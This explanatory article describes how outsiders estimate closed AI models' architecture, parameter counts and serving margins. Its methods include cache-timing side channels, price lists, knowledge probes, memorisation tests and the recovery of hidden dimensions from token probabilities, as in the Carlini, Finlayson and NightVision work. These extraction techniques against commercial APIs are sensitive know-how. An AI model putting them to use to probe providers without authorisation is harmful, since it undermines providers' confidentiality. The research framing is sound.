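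They found caching at eight of the 17, including OpenAI, where they also found it in text-embedding-3-small. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, for uses such as search. These models are mainly either encoders or decoders. In an encoder, every token attends to every other token, including later ones, so changing the end of a text changes the calculations for its beginning. In a decoder, tokens attend only to earlier ones, so the calculations for the beginning stay valid whatever follows.

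OpenAI's model answered faster when only the beginning of a text matched that of an earlier one, which an encoder could not do. The output still changed with the ending, which ruled out a service that simply returned a saved answer for a similar text. If the model is a transformer, the standard type of language model, it must therefore be a decoder, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

In the same test, when a prompt came from the cache, the numbers in its embedding differed from the usual ones by about 0.0001 or less. Gu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI stored the cache at lower precision than it used for fresh calculations, but this is a guess. They attribute some other small differences to requests running on different kinds of chip.

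A positive result is much more informative than a negative one, because caching can go undetected. DeepSeek's API reported that it was reusing cached tokens, but the timings showed no difference. The test doesn't reveal a model's size either, since cache hits were about as easy to detect on small Llama models as on large ones. Companies can also block this source of information. OpenAI stopped sharing the embedding model's cache between customers after Gu and colleagues reported it, and a provider that wanted to hide the architecture as well could delay cached responses until they took as long as uncached ones.

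### Why output costs more than input

Price structure can also be used to infer architecture, if prices follow costs. Pope thinks they roughly do, because rivals can undercut a company that charges far above cost. In the lecture published by Patel, he uses this assumption to interpret several features of the price lists.

Providers usually charge about five times as much for an output token as for an input token. During prefill, one fetch of the parameters serves thousands of tokens from the same prompt, so the cost of a token is mostly arithmetic. During decode, the arithmetic per token is about the same, but the cost of each token also includes a share of the parameter fetch and the reading of its request's KV cache. If prices follow costs, a ratio of five means that the chips spend about five times as long on memory as on arithmetic for each output token.

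In the DeepSeek V3 example on eight H200s, the ratio is 13 with 400 requests in the batch and 10,000 tokens of context each, and about 10 with 650 requests. With 1,000 tokens of context each, the ratio at 650 requests falls to about 6. A ratio of five is therefore believable, but the true ratio should vary with the model, the batch and the customer's prompts, whereas most price lists use five.

OpenAI's prices for long prompts don't fit the theory. A longer context makes every output token more expensive to serve because the chips have to read a longer KV cache, so the output price should rise at least as steeply as the input price. But past the long-prompt threshold, GPT-6 Astra's input price doubles from $10 to $20 while its output price rises only from $50 to $75, which lowers the output-to-input price ratio from 5 to 3.75. GPT-5.3 Codex, on the same price list, has a ratio of 8.

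Discounts for customers who accept delays raise a similar problem. Pope's reasoning implies that a slow mode should save customers little, but Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists input and output at half price for customers who let the company choose when to process their requests. Using these requests to fill chips that would otherwise sit idle could justify the discount without any change in the cost of a busy chip.

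### Why cached input costs a tenth

A company can get the KV cache for an earlier prompt by recomputing it or by loading a saved copy. Pope treats the discount on cached input as a sign of how the costs of these two options compare. The usual 90 percent discount would then mean that storing and loading a copy costs about a tenth as much as recomputing it.

Recomputing the 10,000-token DeepSeek V3 prompt takes 740 trillion FLOPs, or 46 milliseconds on the eight-H200 server at its rated speed. The saved copy is 0.7 gigabytes. Each H200 can load about 64 gigabytes per second from the server's ordinary memory, so all eight can load the copy in about 1.4 milliseconds, 3 percent of the time recomputing takes. A company that charged a tenth of the input price for saved tokens would have plenty of room to cut the price further.

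Companies have since done so. OpenAI charged $0.20 per million cached tokens for GPT-6 Sol, a tenth of its input price, and then halved the rate for GPT-6.1 Sol. The cut coincides with the drop in curvature that Epoch AI measured, and both could result from greater use of sliding-window or linear attention layers. These layers store a fixed amount of data however long the prompt is, so a model that uses more of them has a smaller cache to save and load.

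Anthropic made a larger cut at about the same time. Claude Fable 5.1 kept the base price of Fable 5 but lowered the price of cached input from $1 to $0.25. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presents this as a response to customers' concerns, since an AI agent rereads its whole history at every step and cached input can make up most of its bill. Either a new attention design or a decision to win over companies that run agents could have led to the same price. Without timings for both Fable models, an outsider can't tell which it was.

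### A worked deduction from the long-prompt surcharge

Pope's most ambitious deduction concerns the size of the KV cache. Google charged 50 percent more for Gemini 3.1 when a prompt passed 200,000 tokens. In his equations, the time to read the KV cache overtakes the time for arithmetic at some context length, and the cost per output token then starts to climb. Pope assumes that Google put its surcharge near that point. If the batch is large enough to make the parameter fetch negligible, setting the two times equal gives:

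> KV bytes per token = active parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ (300 × context length)

The 300 is the same ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth that sets the break-even batch. Pope guesses 100 billion active parameters, which at FP8 gives:

> 100 billion × 1 ÷ (300 × 200,000) ≈ 1,667 bytes

This cache is small compared with DeepSeek V3's, which is about 40 times as large at roughly 70 kilobytes per token. Pope still finds the result plausible, if a little low. A model that shared one cache among all its layers, with eight sets of keys and values of 128 numbers each, would store 2,048 numbers per token, or about 2 kilobytes at one byte per number. Sparse attention could also reduce the figure.

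The deduction works only if the surcharge reflects a change in cost, and a company that charges well above cost doesn't need a surcharge. Suppose Claude Opus 5 had a cache as large as DeepSeek V3's. With a million tokens of context, each output token would require reading 70 gigabytes, which would take up one H200's memory bandwidth for about 15 milliseconds. At $2 an hour, that comes to $8 per million output tokens. Anthropic charges $25, and the customer also pays for a million tokens of cached input with every request. Anthropic could therefore charge a flat price whether the cache is small or large.

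OpenAI's surcharge on long prompts looks like a deterrent. According to its *GPT-6 Astra* page, the higher price applies to the full request, so a prompt of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72 and one of 273,000 costs $5.46. The cost of serving a prompt does not double when it grows by 1,000 tokens. AI Central's *The million token models* interprets such tiers as a way to steer developers towards shorter requests.

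OpenAI also uses the same threshold and multiples for Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Luna, whose input prices range from $10 to $0.10. Under Pope's formula, all three would need the same ratio of active parameters to cache size. The surcharge on Sol did not change between GPT-6 and GPT-6.1, although the squared part of its delay fell by 59 percent.

On 13 March 2026, Anthropic dropped its surcharge for long prompts on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 (Willison, 2026) without changing the models. An estimator using Pope's formula would have wrongly inferred that their caches shrank that day. Claude Haiku 5.5, released later, costs five times as much per token once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens. Its cache might be unusually expensive to read, but it is at least as likely that Anthropic set a very low price for the short, high-volume jobs it recommends Haiku for, such as sorting messages, and did not want to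 extend that price to other jobs.

Still, OpenAI's doubled input price for long contexts probably partly reflects its costs. Epoch AI's curves imply that prefill time per token rises by about 45 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 65 percent for Terra, between 272,000 and 900,000 tokens, which covers a good part of the increase. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, also condenses conversations by default before they reach 272,000 tokens. OpenAI has given a quality reason, avoiding cluttered contexts, but short contexts also reduce the computing it does for subscribers.

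### What cache durations suggest about memory

Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to write a prompt to a cache that lasts five minutes, and twice the input price for one that lasts an hour. Pope tries to infer from these durations where the cached data is stored. His rule is that a storage device suits data held for about as long as it takes to read the whole device, which is about 20 milliseconds for an AI chip's memory. He puts it at 1 to 10 seconds for ordinary server memory, about a minute for flash drives and about an hour for spinning disks. He therefore guesses that the five-minute cache uses flash and the one-hour cache uses disks, though he was "kind of shocked" at the idea of anyone using disks.

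The guess about disks is wrong, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page, which states that the saved KV caches are "held in memory only" and are not stored at rest. The price could have covered even GPU memory, the most expensive kind. For Opus 5.5, keeping a million tokens for an hour instead of five minutes costs $3 more. If its cache were as large per token as DeepSeek V3's, those tokens would fill half of an H200's memory, and half an H200 rents for about $1 an hour.

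For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price to keep a prompt cached for at least 30 minutes and 2.5 times for at least 12 hours. According to its documentation, it may keep encrypted KV caches in storage attached to the chips. Microsoft's *Prompt caching* page says that its cloud service for OpenAI models moves 24-hour caches to such storage when memory is full. Lockwood, in *KV cache*, takes this storage to be flash drives inside the server.

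The extra holding time costs about 0.8 times the input price per hour at Anthropic and 0.1 times at OpenAI. That gap is consistent with Anthropic storing its cache in memory and OpenAI using flash. But both charge 1.25 times the input price, for five minutes at Anthropic and 30 minutes at OpenAI, so the multiples look like round numbers rather than exact measures of storage cost. Companies can also copy each other's durations. DeepInfra's *Prompt cache retention* documentation lists the same windows of five minutes and one hour. Five minutes is also roughly how long a person might take to read an answer and reply, so it would be a sensible choice on any kind of storage.

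## Estimating size from a model's answers and probabilities

A model's parameters have to store every fact it can recall, so a model that can recall more obscure facts probably has more parameters. An outsider can test recall with ordinary questions, without knowing the company's chips, batch sizes or margins. Estimates based on speed and price depend on those details, so the outsider can use the recall test to check them.

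### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Bojie Li, chief scientist of the AI assistant startup Pine AI, introduced the best-known test of this kind in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (April 2026). He argues that better training can pack more reasoning skill into the same number of parameters but can't compress a fact that nothing else implies. For example, a founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits to record. Research that Li cites suggests that language models store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so the year needs roughly two to five parameters.

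At that rate a few thousand parameters could hold 1,400 founding years, so the facts in a test can't directly prove that a model is large. The questions instead serve as a sample of what the model knows. A few facts appear all over the web, a great many appear only once or twice, and larger models memorise rarer facts. Li's test measures how rare a fact can be before each model no longer knows it.

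The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly easy ones, because a model can't write questions about facts it doesn't know. Another 557 come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 ask for a computer scientist's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Li added the last 97 largely by hand. A tier 1 question asks for the capital of Norway, a tier 5 question asks what year Eliot, Maine, was founded, and a tier 7 question asks which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada).

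Li assigned questions to tiers using six reference models of increasing size. A question goes into tier 3, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. Tier 7 holds the questions that all six get wrong. Li dropped about 15 percent of the candidate questions because a smaller model got them right and a larger one got them wrong, which is usually a sign that the question is ambiguous.

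A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores. Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

> score = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.242

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to a model's test score. An outsider can estimate a closed model's size by solving the equation for the number of parameters. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.1 percent with reasoning turned on. Subtracting 0.242 from 0.751 and dividing by 0.159 gives 3.2, the base-10 logarithm of the parameter count in billions, so the estimate is about 1.6 trillion parameters. Scoring five points higher would roughly double the estimate.

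### How accurate the test is on known models

The line explains 91 percent of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.91). To see how well it predicts sizes, Li removed each open-weight model in turn, refitted the line to the other 92 and estimated the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48. Estimates were within 2× of the true size for 72 percent of the models and within 3× for 86 percent. The 90 percent prediction interval extends about 3.2× in each direction, so an estimate of 1 trillion parameters gives a range of roughly 300 billion to 3.2 trillion.

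These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. Li excluded some open-weight models from the set of 93 because they refused too many questions or had lost knowledge in post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Nobody can screen closed models this way, because recognising an outlier requires knowing its size. Some recent open-weight models also score far higher than their size predicts. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, but its score implies 1.5 trillion. If developers of closed models use similar training methods, the line will overestimate the size of their models too.

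The largest closed models are also bigger than any model in the sample. The only open-weight models in the sample with a trillion or more parameters are Moonshot's Kimi K2 models, at about 1 trillion, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 1.6 trillion. Any estimate above 1.6 trillion therefore extrapolates the fitted line beyond the data.

The test helps distinguish total from active parameters, which is difficult with methods based on speed. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explain 67 percent of the variation in scores and active parameters explain 41 percent, which makes sense if all the experts store facts. This gap overstates the advantage of total parameters, because most of the open models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, too narrow a range for a good fit. In an earlier version of the data, the median fold error was 1.49× for total parameters and 1.69× for active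 ones.

Ordinary benchmarks are poor measures of size because small models keep getting better at them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models of a given size gain about 2 points a month. On Li's test they gain 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the uncertainty range extends to 0.33 points a month, a rate that would inflate a size estimate about threefold over two years.

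### The dispute over the first version

The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, Claude Opus 4.6 at 5.3 trillion, o1 at 3.5 trillion and GPT-4o at 0.72 trillion. The figures spread quickly on Twitter. Two writers on the forum LessWrong, Benjamin and Lawrence, reran the analysis from the published code and found two main problems.

The larger problem was in the scoring. The first version gave a model one point for a correct answer, nothing for a refusal and minus one for a wrong answer. Small models tend to guess when they don't know, so they scored below zero on the hard tiers. According to the paper, these negative scores were kept, but the code raised them to zero. With that change, models under 1 billion parameters averaged about 5 percent and models over 500 billion about 57 percent. Without it, the averages were −39 and 51 percent.

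The floor squeezed the scores into a narrower range, which flattened the line, so the same gain in score corresponded to a larger gain in estimated size. Ten extra points multiplied the estimated size by 4.8 with the floor and by 2.3 without it. The floor therefore inflated the estimates most for the models with the highest scores.

The second problem was faulty questions, which Benjamin and Lawrence flagged in 131 of 1,400 cases (9.4 percent), including a quarter of the questions about researchers. Many names belonged to several people or places. One question asked which country contains Cape Simpson and accepted only Greenland, but Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson. Another marked "databases" as the wrong field for Dan Suciu, whose most-cited work is about databases.

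Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 trillion parameters. Li then revised the paper to drop 89 faulty questions and report 90 percent bands. The new version also doesn't penalize wrong answers, so the floor no longer matters. The table compares the three sets of estimates, in trillions of parameters. Its last two rows are open-weight models of known size.

| Model | First version | Benjamin and Lawrence | Revised version | Revised 90% band |
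|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.5 to 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 5.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 to 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.23 to 2.4 |
| o1 | 3.5 | – | 1.3 | 0.4 to 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | – | 0.39 | 0.12 to 1.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 (true size 1.0) | 3.1 | 0.68 | 1.4 | 0.44 to 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 (true size 0.67) | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.2 to 2.1 |

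The revised figures for o1 and GPT-4o, and the bands in the last four rows, come from applying the paper's line and interval to each model's score.

Kimi K2.5 is the most useful check because it is the largest model in the table whose size is known. The first version overestimated its size threefold, the reanalysis underestimated it by a third, and the revision overestimated it by 40 percent. But Kimi K2.5 was also one of the six reference models, so its score is somewhat inflated by design. This inflation is worse for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the largest reference model, which the first version estimated at 41 trillion parameters, so the revised paper leaves the Gemini 3 family out of its main list of estimates.

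Removing the floor makes the line fit the open-weight models worse, lowering the R² from 0.92 to 0.82 and widening the 90 percent interval from 3× to 5.7×, so the resulting estimate of 1.5 trillion for GPT-5.5 isn't necessarily right. Benjamin and Lawrence present it as evidence that the method is too sensitive to choices the researcher makes, not as a confident estimate.

The revised paper shows that this sensitivity remains. With no penalty for wrong answers, the fitted line gives estimates of 2.2 trillion parameters for GPT-4.1 and 0.54 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7 with reasoning off. If each wrong answer loses one point and the floor stays, both estimates are 1.2 trillion. The penalty lowers the estimate for GPT-4.1 because it almost always guesses, and raises the estimate for Opus 4.7 because it often declines to answer. The fit to open-weight models doesn't show which rule is better,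 since the R² stays between 0.91 and 0.94 for every penalty Li tried with the floor. He chose no penalty because it leaves nothing to adjust, even though a small penalty fits slightly better.

The faulty questions seem to have mattered less than the scoring. In the revised version, removing the 89 questions changed the estimates for leading models by less than 5 percent, but that test used the new scoring. Under the old rules, a model that gave a better answer than the official one lost a point in addition to not earning one, so faulty questions could have distorted the estimates more.

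### The o1 and GPT-4o test

Two products that share a base model, the large model a company pretrains before adapting it to different uses, should have the same number of parameters, so comparing their size estimates is one way to check the estimates without knowing the true size. Outsiders widely believe that OpenAI made o1, its first reasoning model, by further training GPT-4o's base model on reasoning problems. Yet the first version of the paper estimated o1 at almost five times the size of GPT-4o, and the ratio in the revised version is still 3.3.

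Most of the gap between o1 and GPT-4o comes from facts of medium obscurity. The two models scored almost the same on the easiest questions. On tier 4, o1 scored 94 percent and GPT-4o 80 percent, and on tier 5 they scored 77 and 56 percent. On tiers 6 and 7 the gap narrowed to 6 or 7 points.

Reasoning could produce this pattern without any extra parameters. GPT-4o has to answer almost immediately, while o1 can first write out what it remembers about a town or a researcher and choose among several candidate answers. This would help most with facts the model has stored but can't easily retrieve, and least with facts it never learned. Li compared 30 models with reasoning on and off. Turning it on raised the score by 2.3 points on average, and the gain was largest on tiers 3 and 4 and vanished on tier 7.

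The effect of reasoning is much larger in some individual models than on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but the line gives 2.2 trillion with reasoning on and only 181 billion with it off. For Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates are about 850 billion with reasoning on and 100 billion with it off. The effect is reversed for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 225 billion with reasoning on and 1.1 trillion with it off, probably because reasoning makes it more cautious. Given these differences, a ratio of 3.3 between o1 and GPT-4o is not surprising.

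Post-training can also change how often a model guesses. Under the revised scoring a guess can't lose points, so a model that always answers will look larger than one that says it doesn't know. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 percent of tier 5 questions and scored 51.1 percent overall, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15 percent and scored 72.6 percent. With reasoning off, the size estimates fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.54 trillion for Opus 4.7 and 0.24 trillion for Opus 4.8. Li attributes this drop to more frequent refusals rather than smaller models and treats the later figures as lower bounds.

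The premise may also be wrong, since OpenAI could have built o1 on a different base model or trained GPT-4o's base model for longer. But the test makes the same kind of error on a pair with firmer evidence of equal size. Anthropic described Opus 4.1 as a post-training update of Opus 4, which implies the same size, yet the estimates for the two models, with reasoning on and off, range from about 50 to 850 billion parameters.

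The estimates agree better when the models behave alike. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro probably share their parameters, because when both get an obscure question wrong, they give the same wrong answer 56 percent of the time. Models from different companies almost never do. The line gives estimates of about 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-5 and 2.1 trillion for GPT-5 Pro. Comparisons are therefore most useful between models from one company that have similar refusal rates and the same reasoning setting.

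### Checking explanations based on price

Prices alone don't show whether GPT-5.2 Pro, which cost 12 times as much as GPT-5.2, was a larger model. On Li's test, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 68.8 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 68.0 percent, which corresponds to a size ratio of about 1.1. This supports the idea that customers were paying for more computation by the same model.

Anthropic may have cut the price of Opus by two thirds in November 2025 because Opus 4.5 was a smaller model than Opus 4.1. If Opus 4.5 had a third of the parameters, it should have scored about 7.6 points lower. With reasoning on, Opus 4.1 scored 70.7 percent and Opus 4.5 scored 70.6 percent. This makes cheaper serving or a thinner margin a more likely explanation for the price cut than a much smaller model. The evidence is not strong, since a smaller model could have matched the score if Anthropic had trained it for longer or if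 it refused less often.

### Lower bounds from famous books

Nikolić tests how well models have memorised famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, instead of testing obscure facts. Almost every developer trains on these texts many times over, so differences in training data should matter less. The method gives a minimum size instead of a best guess.

For each of 37 texts, Nikolić took short passages of 4 to 24 tokens from random places and asked the model for the next word. Larger models get more of these right. Four recent, little-known texts provide a baseline for how well each model predicts words it probably hasn't memorised. The full test uses 123,000 prompts and produces 444 accuracy figures per model. Principal component analysis then combines these into the one weighted sum that best separates the models.

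Nikolić fitted a curve that predicts a model's size from that number, using 19 dense open-weight models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. The curve explained 95 percent of the variation. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, every prediction was within a factor of two of the actual size.

A second method compares two models by taking the difference in their accuracy on each text. If the models were equally large, each text would be equally likely to favour either one, so a consistent advantage across the texts suggests that the more accurate model is larger. Across all pairs of the 19 dense models, the method was correct in about 90 percent of the cases where it judged one model larger.

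Mixture-of-experts models complicate both methods because each token uses only some of the parameters. Nikolić therefore calculates two minimum sizes and keeps the higher one. The first is half the curve's estimate, and the second is the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly beats. For all 16 open mixture-of-experts models in the study, the result was below the true size. The curve gave 302 billion parameters for WizardLM-2, which has 176 billion, although Nikolić argues that it should never overestimate a mixture-of-experts model. Halving that estimate to 151 billion kept the first minimum below the true size.

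The table shows results for several closed models, in billions of parameters, with two open models of about 1 trillion parameters for comparison.

| Model | Minimum size | Curve's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 | 866 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 | 563 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 405 | 638 |
| GPT-5.3 | 217 | 435 |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 | 163 |
| GPT-4o | 111 | 139 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 | 99 |
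| Kimi K2.5 (true size 1,000) | 405 | 667 |
| MiMo-V2-Pro (true size 1,000) | 111 | 198 |

Several models have a minimum of exactly 405 billion parameters because the largest dense models available for comparison are that size. The minimum for Opus 4.6 is consistent with the 1 to 3 trillion suggested by its speed, and the minimum for GPT-4o rules out only the very bottom of Erdil's range of 100 to 400 billion.

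Nikolić attributes the differences between companies to strategy, with some letting their models grow and others keeping them small. That explanation is uncertain, because the two open models in the table, Kimi K2.5 and MiMo-V2-Pro, are about the same size but have minimums that differ by a factor of almost four. GPT-5.4 has the same minimum as MiMo-V2-Pro, so it could also have a trillion parameters. OpenAI may use sparser models, or its post-training may make them worse at continuing a text word for word. If a company trained a model not to recite old books, the method would underestimate its size.

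A minimum can show that another estimate is too low. Nikolić estimates that Claude Sonnet 4 has at least 405 billion parameters. Its score on Li's test, with reasoning off, implies about 50 billion, and the top of the estimated range is about 160 billion. Refusals would explain the conflict, because a model that refuses to discuss an obscure researcher will still complete a line from *Alice in Wonderland*.

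### What token probabilities revealed in 2024

In 2024, outsiders used token probabilities to measure the exact hidden dimension of a closed model, which is one part of its architecture. For each new token, a model reduces everything it has computed to a list of numbers. The hidden dimension is the length of this list, often a few thousand. The model multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may have more than 100,000 entries, and converts the scores into probabilities.

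All those scores therefore depend on only a few thousand numbers. Suppose the hidden dimension is 4,096 and an outsider collects the full list of scores for each of 5,000 prompts. At most 4,096 of the lists can be independent, and the rest must be weighted sums of the others. The number of independent lists, called the rank, shows the hidden dimension.

Two teams, led by Nicholas Carlini and Matthew Finlayson, published this result independently in 2024. Most companies didn't return full lists of scores, but some let customers see the probabilities of the most likely tokens and raise or lower the score of any token, which was enough to reconstruct the lists. Finlayson's team estimated a hidden dimension of about 4,096 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Carlini's team also recovered the final matrix, up to a rotation that can't be determined from outside.

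The hidden dimension alone is a poor guide to a model's total size. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B both have a hidden dimension of 4,096, but the Qwen model has about 30 times as many parameters. The hidden dimension is useful only when combined with other evidence, such as the number of layers and experts.

Companies responded by restricting their APIs. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most no longer let customers adjust token scores and reveal at most the probability of the token the model produced. The 2024 methods don't work under those limits.

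### NightVision

Ellis and colleagues published NightVision in July 2026 to find out how much the remaining information reveals. The method needs only the probability of each token the model returns and the model's response time.

The first stage estimates the hidden dimension by the same principle as the 2024 work. Because the API reveals one probability at a time, NightVision samples each of many prompts repeatedly until a shared set of tokens has appeared under most of them. The probabilities of those tokens fill in a smaller table, whose rank again indicates the hidden dimension. The measurements are noisy, so the method has to estimate where the signal ends and the noise begins, and it rounds the result to a multiple of 128.

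The second stage estimates the number of layers from the delay on long prompts. Ellis and colleagues assume that full attention dominates the delay, which gives:

> delay ≈ fixed delay + constant × layers × (prompt length)² × hidden dimension

They time models of known design to find the fixed delay and the constant, then solve for the number of layers. They then estimate the parameter count with a standard formula for a dense model like Llama, in which the count grows with the number of layers times the square of the hidden dimension. An error in the hidden dimension partly cancels out. If the hidden dimension is 40 percent too high, the estimated number of layers falls by a factor of 1.4, so the parameter count is about 1.4 times the true value instead of 2 times.

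Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters. Its estimate of the hidden dimension was off by 23 percent on average and exactly right for four models. When the hidden dimension was already known accurately, the average error for models with more than 3 billion parameters was about 53 percent for both the number of layers and the parameter count. Using NightVision's own estimate of the hidden dimension instead raised the average error in the parameter count to about 65 percent. With an error of that size, an estimate that is too high is 1.65 times the true count, while one that is too low means the true count is almost 3 times the estimate.

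The method also typically takes about 400 billion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as the 2024 method would need. At list prices for input, that would cost about $40,000 on GPT-6 Luna and $3.2 million on GPT-6.2 Astra. The method would work on those services only if they returned token probabilities.

Applying the timing stage to a frontier model would strain its assumptions much more than the tests did. Ellis and colleagues ran the test models on their own servers and have not tried the timing stage on commercial mixture-of-experts services. A company's chips could be many times faster than those used for calibration. Attention design also affects the estimate. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models needed a different constant from the others, probably because most of their layers use linear attention. Epoch AI found almost no squared part in the delays of Claude Sonnet 5, so the formula would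 give an estimate of almost no layers.

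## Estimating serving costs and profit margins

Anyone who has guessed a model's size and the chips it runs on can estimate what each token costs to serve. Comparing that cost with the list price gives a profit margin. People who argue about AI companies' profits often misunderstand one another because they mean different margins.

### Which margin

API gross margin is the share of API revenue left after subtracting the cost of computing for paid requests. Company gross margin also subtracts costs such as serving free users. Operating profit subtracts the remaining operating costs, above all training new models. A company with an API gross margin of 70 percent and a company gross margin of 45 percent still makes an operating loss if training and staff cost more than 45 percent of its revenue.

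OpenAI's figures for 2025 show the same spread. According to press reports of its internal numbers, OpenAI kept about 70 percent of revenue in October 2025 after paying for the computing used by paying customers, up from 52 percent at the end of 2024 and 35 percent in January 2024. Other reports put its gross margin for all of 2025 at about 33 percent, down from 40 percent in 2024. The cost of serving free users probably explains much of the gap. OpenAI's audited accounts, as summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* from the journalist Ed Zitron's reporting, show an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion. OpenAI spent about $2.60 for every dollar it earned, but it could still have made money on each paid request.

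For the same reason, Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* could describe an 85 percent margin days before Anthropic reported an operating loss for the third quarter of 2026.

### The cost of a Mythos 5 token

In mid-2026 Nesov estimated the API gross margin on Anthropic's Mythos 5 from hardware costs. Nesov guessed from training budgets and rack memory that the model has 1.3 trillion active and 10 trillion total parameters, and assumed that Anthropic serves it at FP8 on racks of NVIDIA GB300 chips. Renting a gigawatt of these chips, about 450,000 of them, costs roughly $13 billion a year on a long contract, or $3.30 per chip-hour.

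Arithmetic limits the speed of prefill, so the cost of input depends on FLOPs. A GB300 can do 5,000 trillion per second, and Nesov assumes that it achieves 60 percent of that:

> 1.3 trillion × 2 × 1 million tokens = 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs
>
> 2.6 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁵ × 60%) ≈ 870 seconds, or 0.24 chip-hours
>
> 0.24 × $3.30 ≈ $0.79 per million input tokens

Anthropic charges $10, which leaves a margin of 92 percent on input that is not in the cache.

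For output, memory is the limit, and the answer depends on the size of the KV cache. Nesov estimates this as 0.2 bytes times the square root of the active parameters, which gives 230 kilobytes per token for Mythos 5. If the average conversation is 500,000 tokens long, its cache takes up 115 gigabytes. Parameters fill half of the rack's 21 trillion bytes, which leaves room for the caches of about 87 conversations. On every pass, each conversation has to pay for reading its own cache and for one 87th of the parameters, which also comes to 115 gigabytes. Nesov assumes that multi-token prediction produces three tokens per pass and that the chips achieve 70 percent of their 8 trillion bytes per second:

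> 1 million tokens ÷ 3 ≈ 333,000 passes
>
> 333,000 × 230 gigabytes ≈ 7.7 × 10¹⁶ bytes
>
> 7.7 × 10¹⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹² × 70%) ≈ 13,700 seconds, or 3.8 chip-hours
>
> 3.8 × $3.30 ≈ $12.50 per million output tokens

At a price of $50, the margin on output is 75 percent. Output costs 16 times as much as input in this calculation, but Anthropic charges only five times as much for it, so its margin on input is higher.

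For Opus 4.8, Nesov assumes 650 billion active parameters on Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, which are slower but rent for only about $1.23 an hour. The same steps give costs of $0.57 for input and $9 for output. At prices of $5 and $25, the margins are 89 and 64 percent.

### From token costs to an overall margin

The overall margin depends on what customers buy, and they mostly buy input. Nesov assumes that 98 percent of tokens are input, slightly below the share on OpenRouter, and that 80 to 95 percent of that input comes from the cache. Nesov treats cached input, which sells for a tenth of the normal price, as free to serve. With 80 percent of the input cached, a million Mythos 5 tokens break down like this:

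| Type of token | Number | Revenue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 784,000 | $0.78 | $0 |
| New input | 196,000 | $1.96 | $0.15 |
| Output | 20,000 | $1.00 | $0.25 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | $3.74 | $0.40 |

The estimated margin for Mythos 5 is 89 percent. With 95 percent of the input cached, revenue falls to $2.42 and cost to $0.29, for a margin of 88 percent. The same calculation for Opus 4.8 gives a margin of 83 to 84 percent. Output makes up 2 percent of the tokens but 62 to 87 percent of the cost of serving Mythos 5, so the estimate depends mainly on the cost of output.

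The narrow ranges reflect only the uncertainty in the cache rate. Cached input matters more to revenue than its low price would imply. Claude Fable 5.1 has the same prices as Mythos 5 except for cheaper cached input. If it costs as much to serve as Nesov estimates for Mythos 5, its margin is 83 to 87 percent.

### How far the margin moves

Two of Nesov's assumptions are especially uncertain. The first is that each pass produces three tokens, since Anthropic has not disclosed whether it uses multi-token prediction or how well it works. The second is the price of chips. Nesov uses long-term rental prices, but notes that SpaceX has sold computing capacity to Anthropic and Google at 2.6 to 4 times the normal long-term price. The table shows how the estimates for Mythos 5 change when chips cost three times as much, when each pass produces only one token, and when both are true. Every row assumes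 that 80 percent of the input comes from the cache.

| Price per chip-hour | Output tokens per pass | Cost per million tokens, all types | API gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.30 | 3 | $0.40 | 89% |
| $3.30 | 1 | $0.90 | 76% |
| $9.90 | 3 | $1.21 | 68% |
| $9.90 | 1 | $2.71 | 27% |

Either change alone leaves a healthy margin. Even both together leave a profit on each request.

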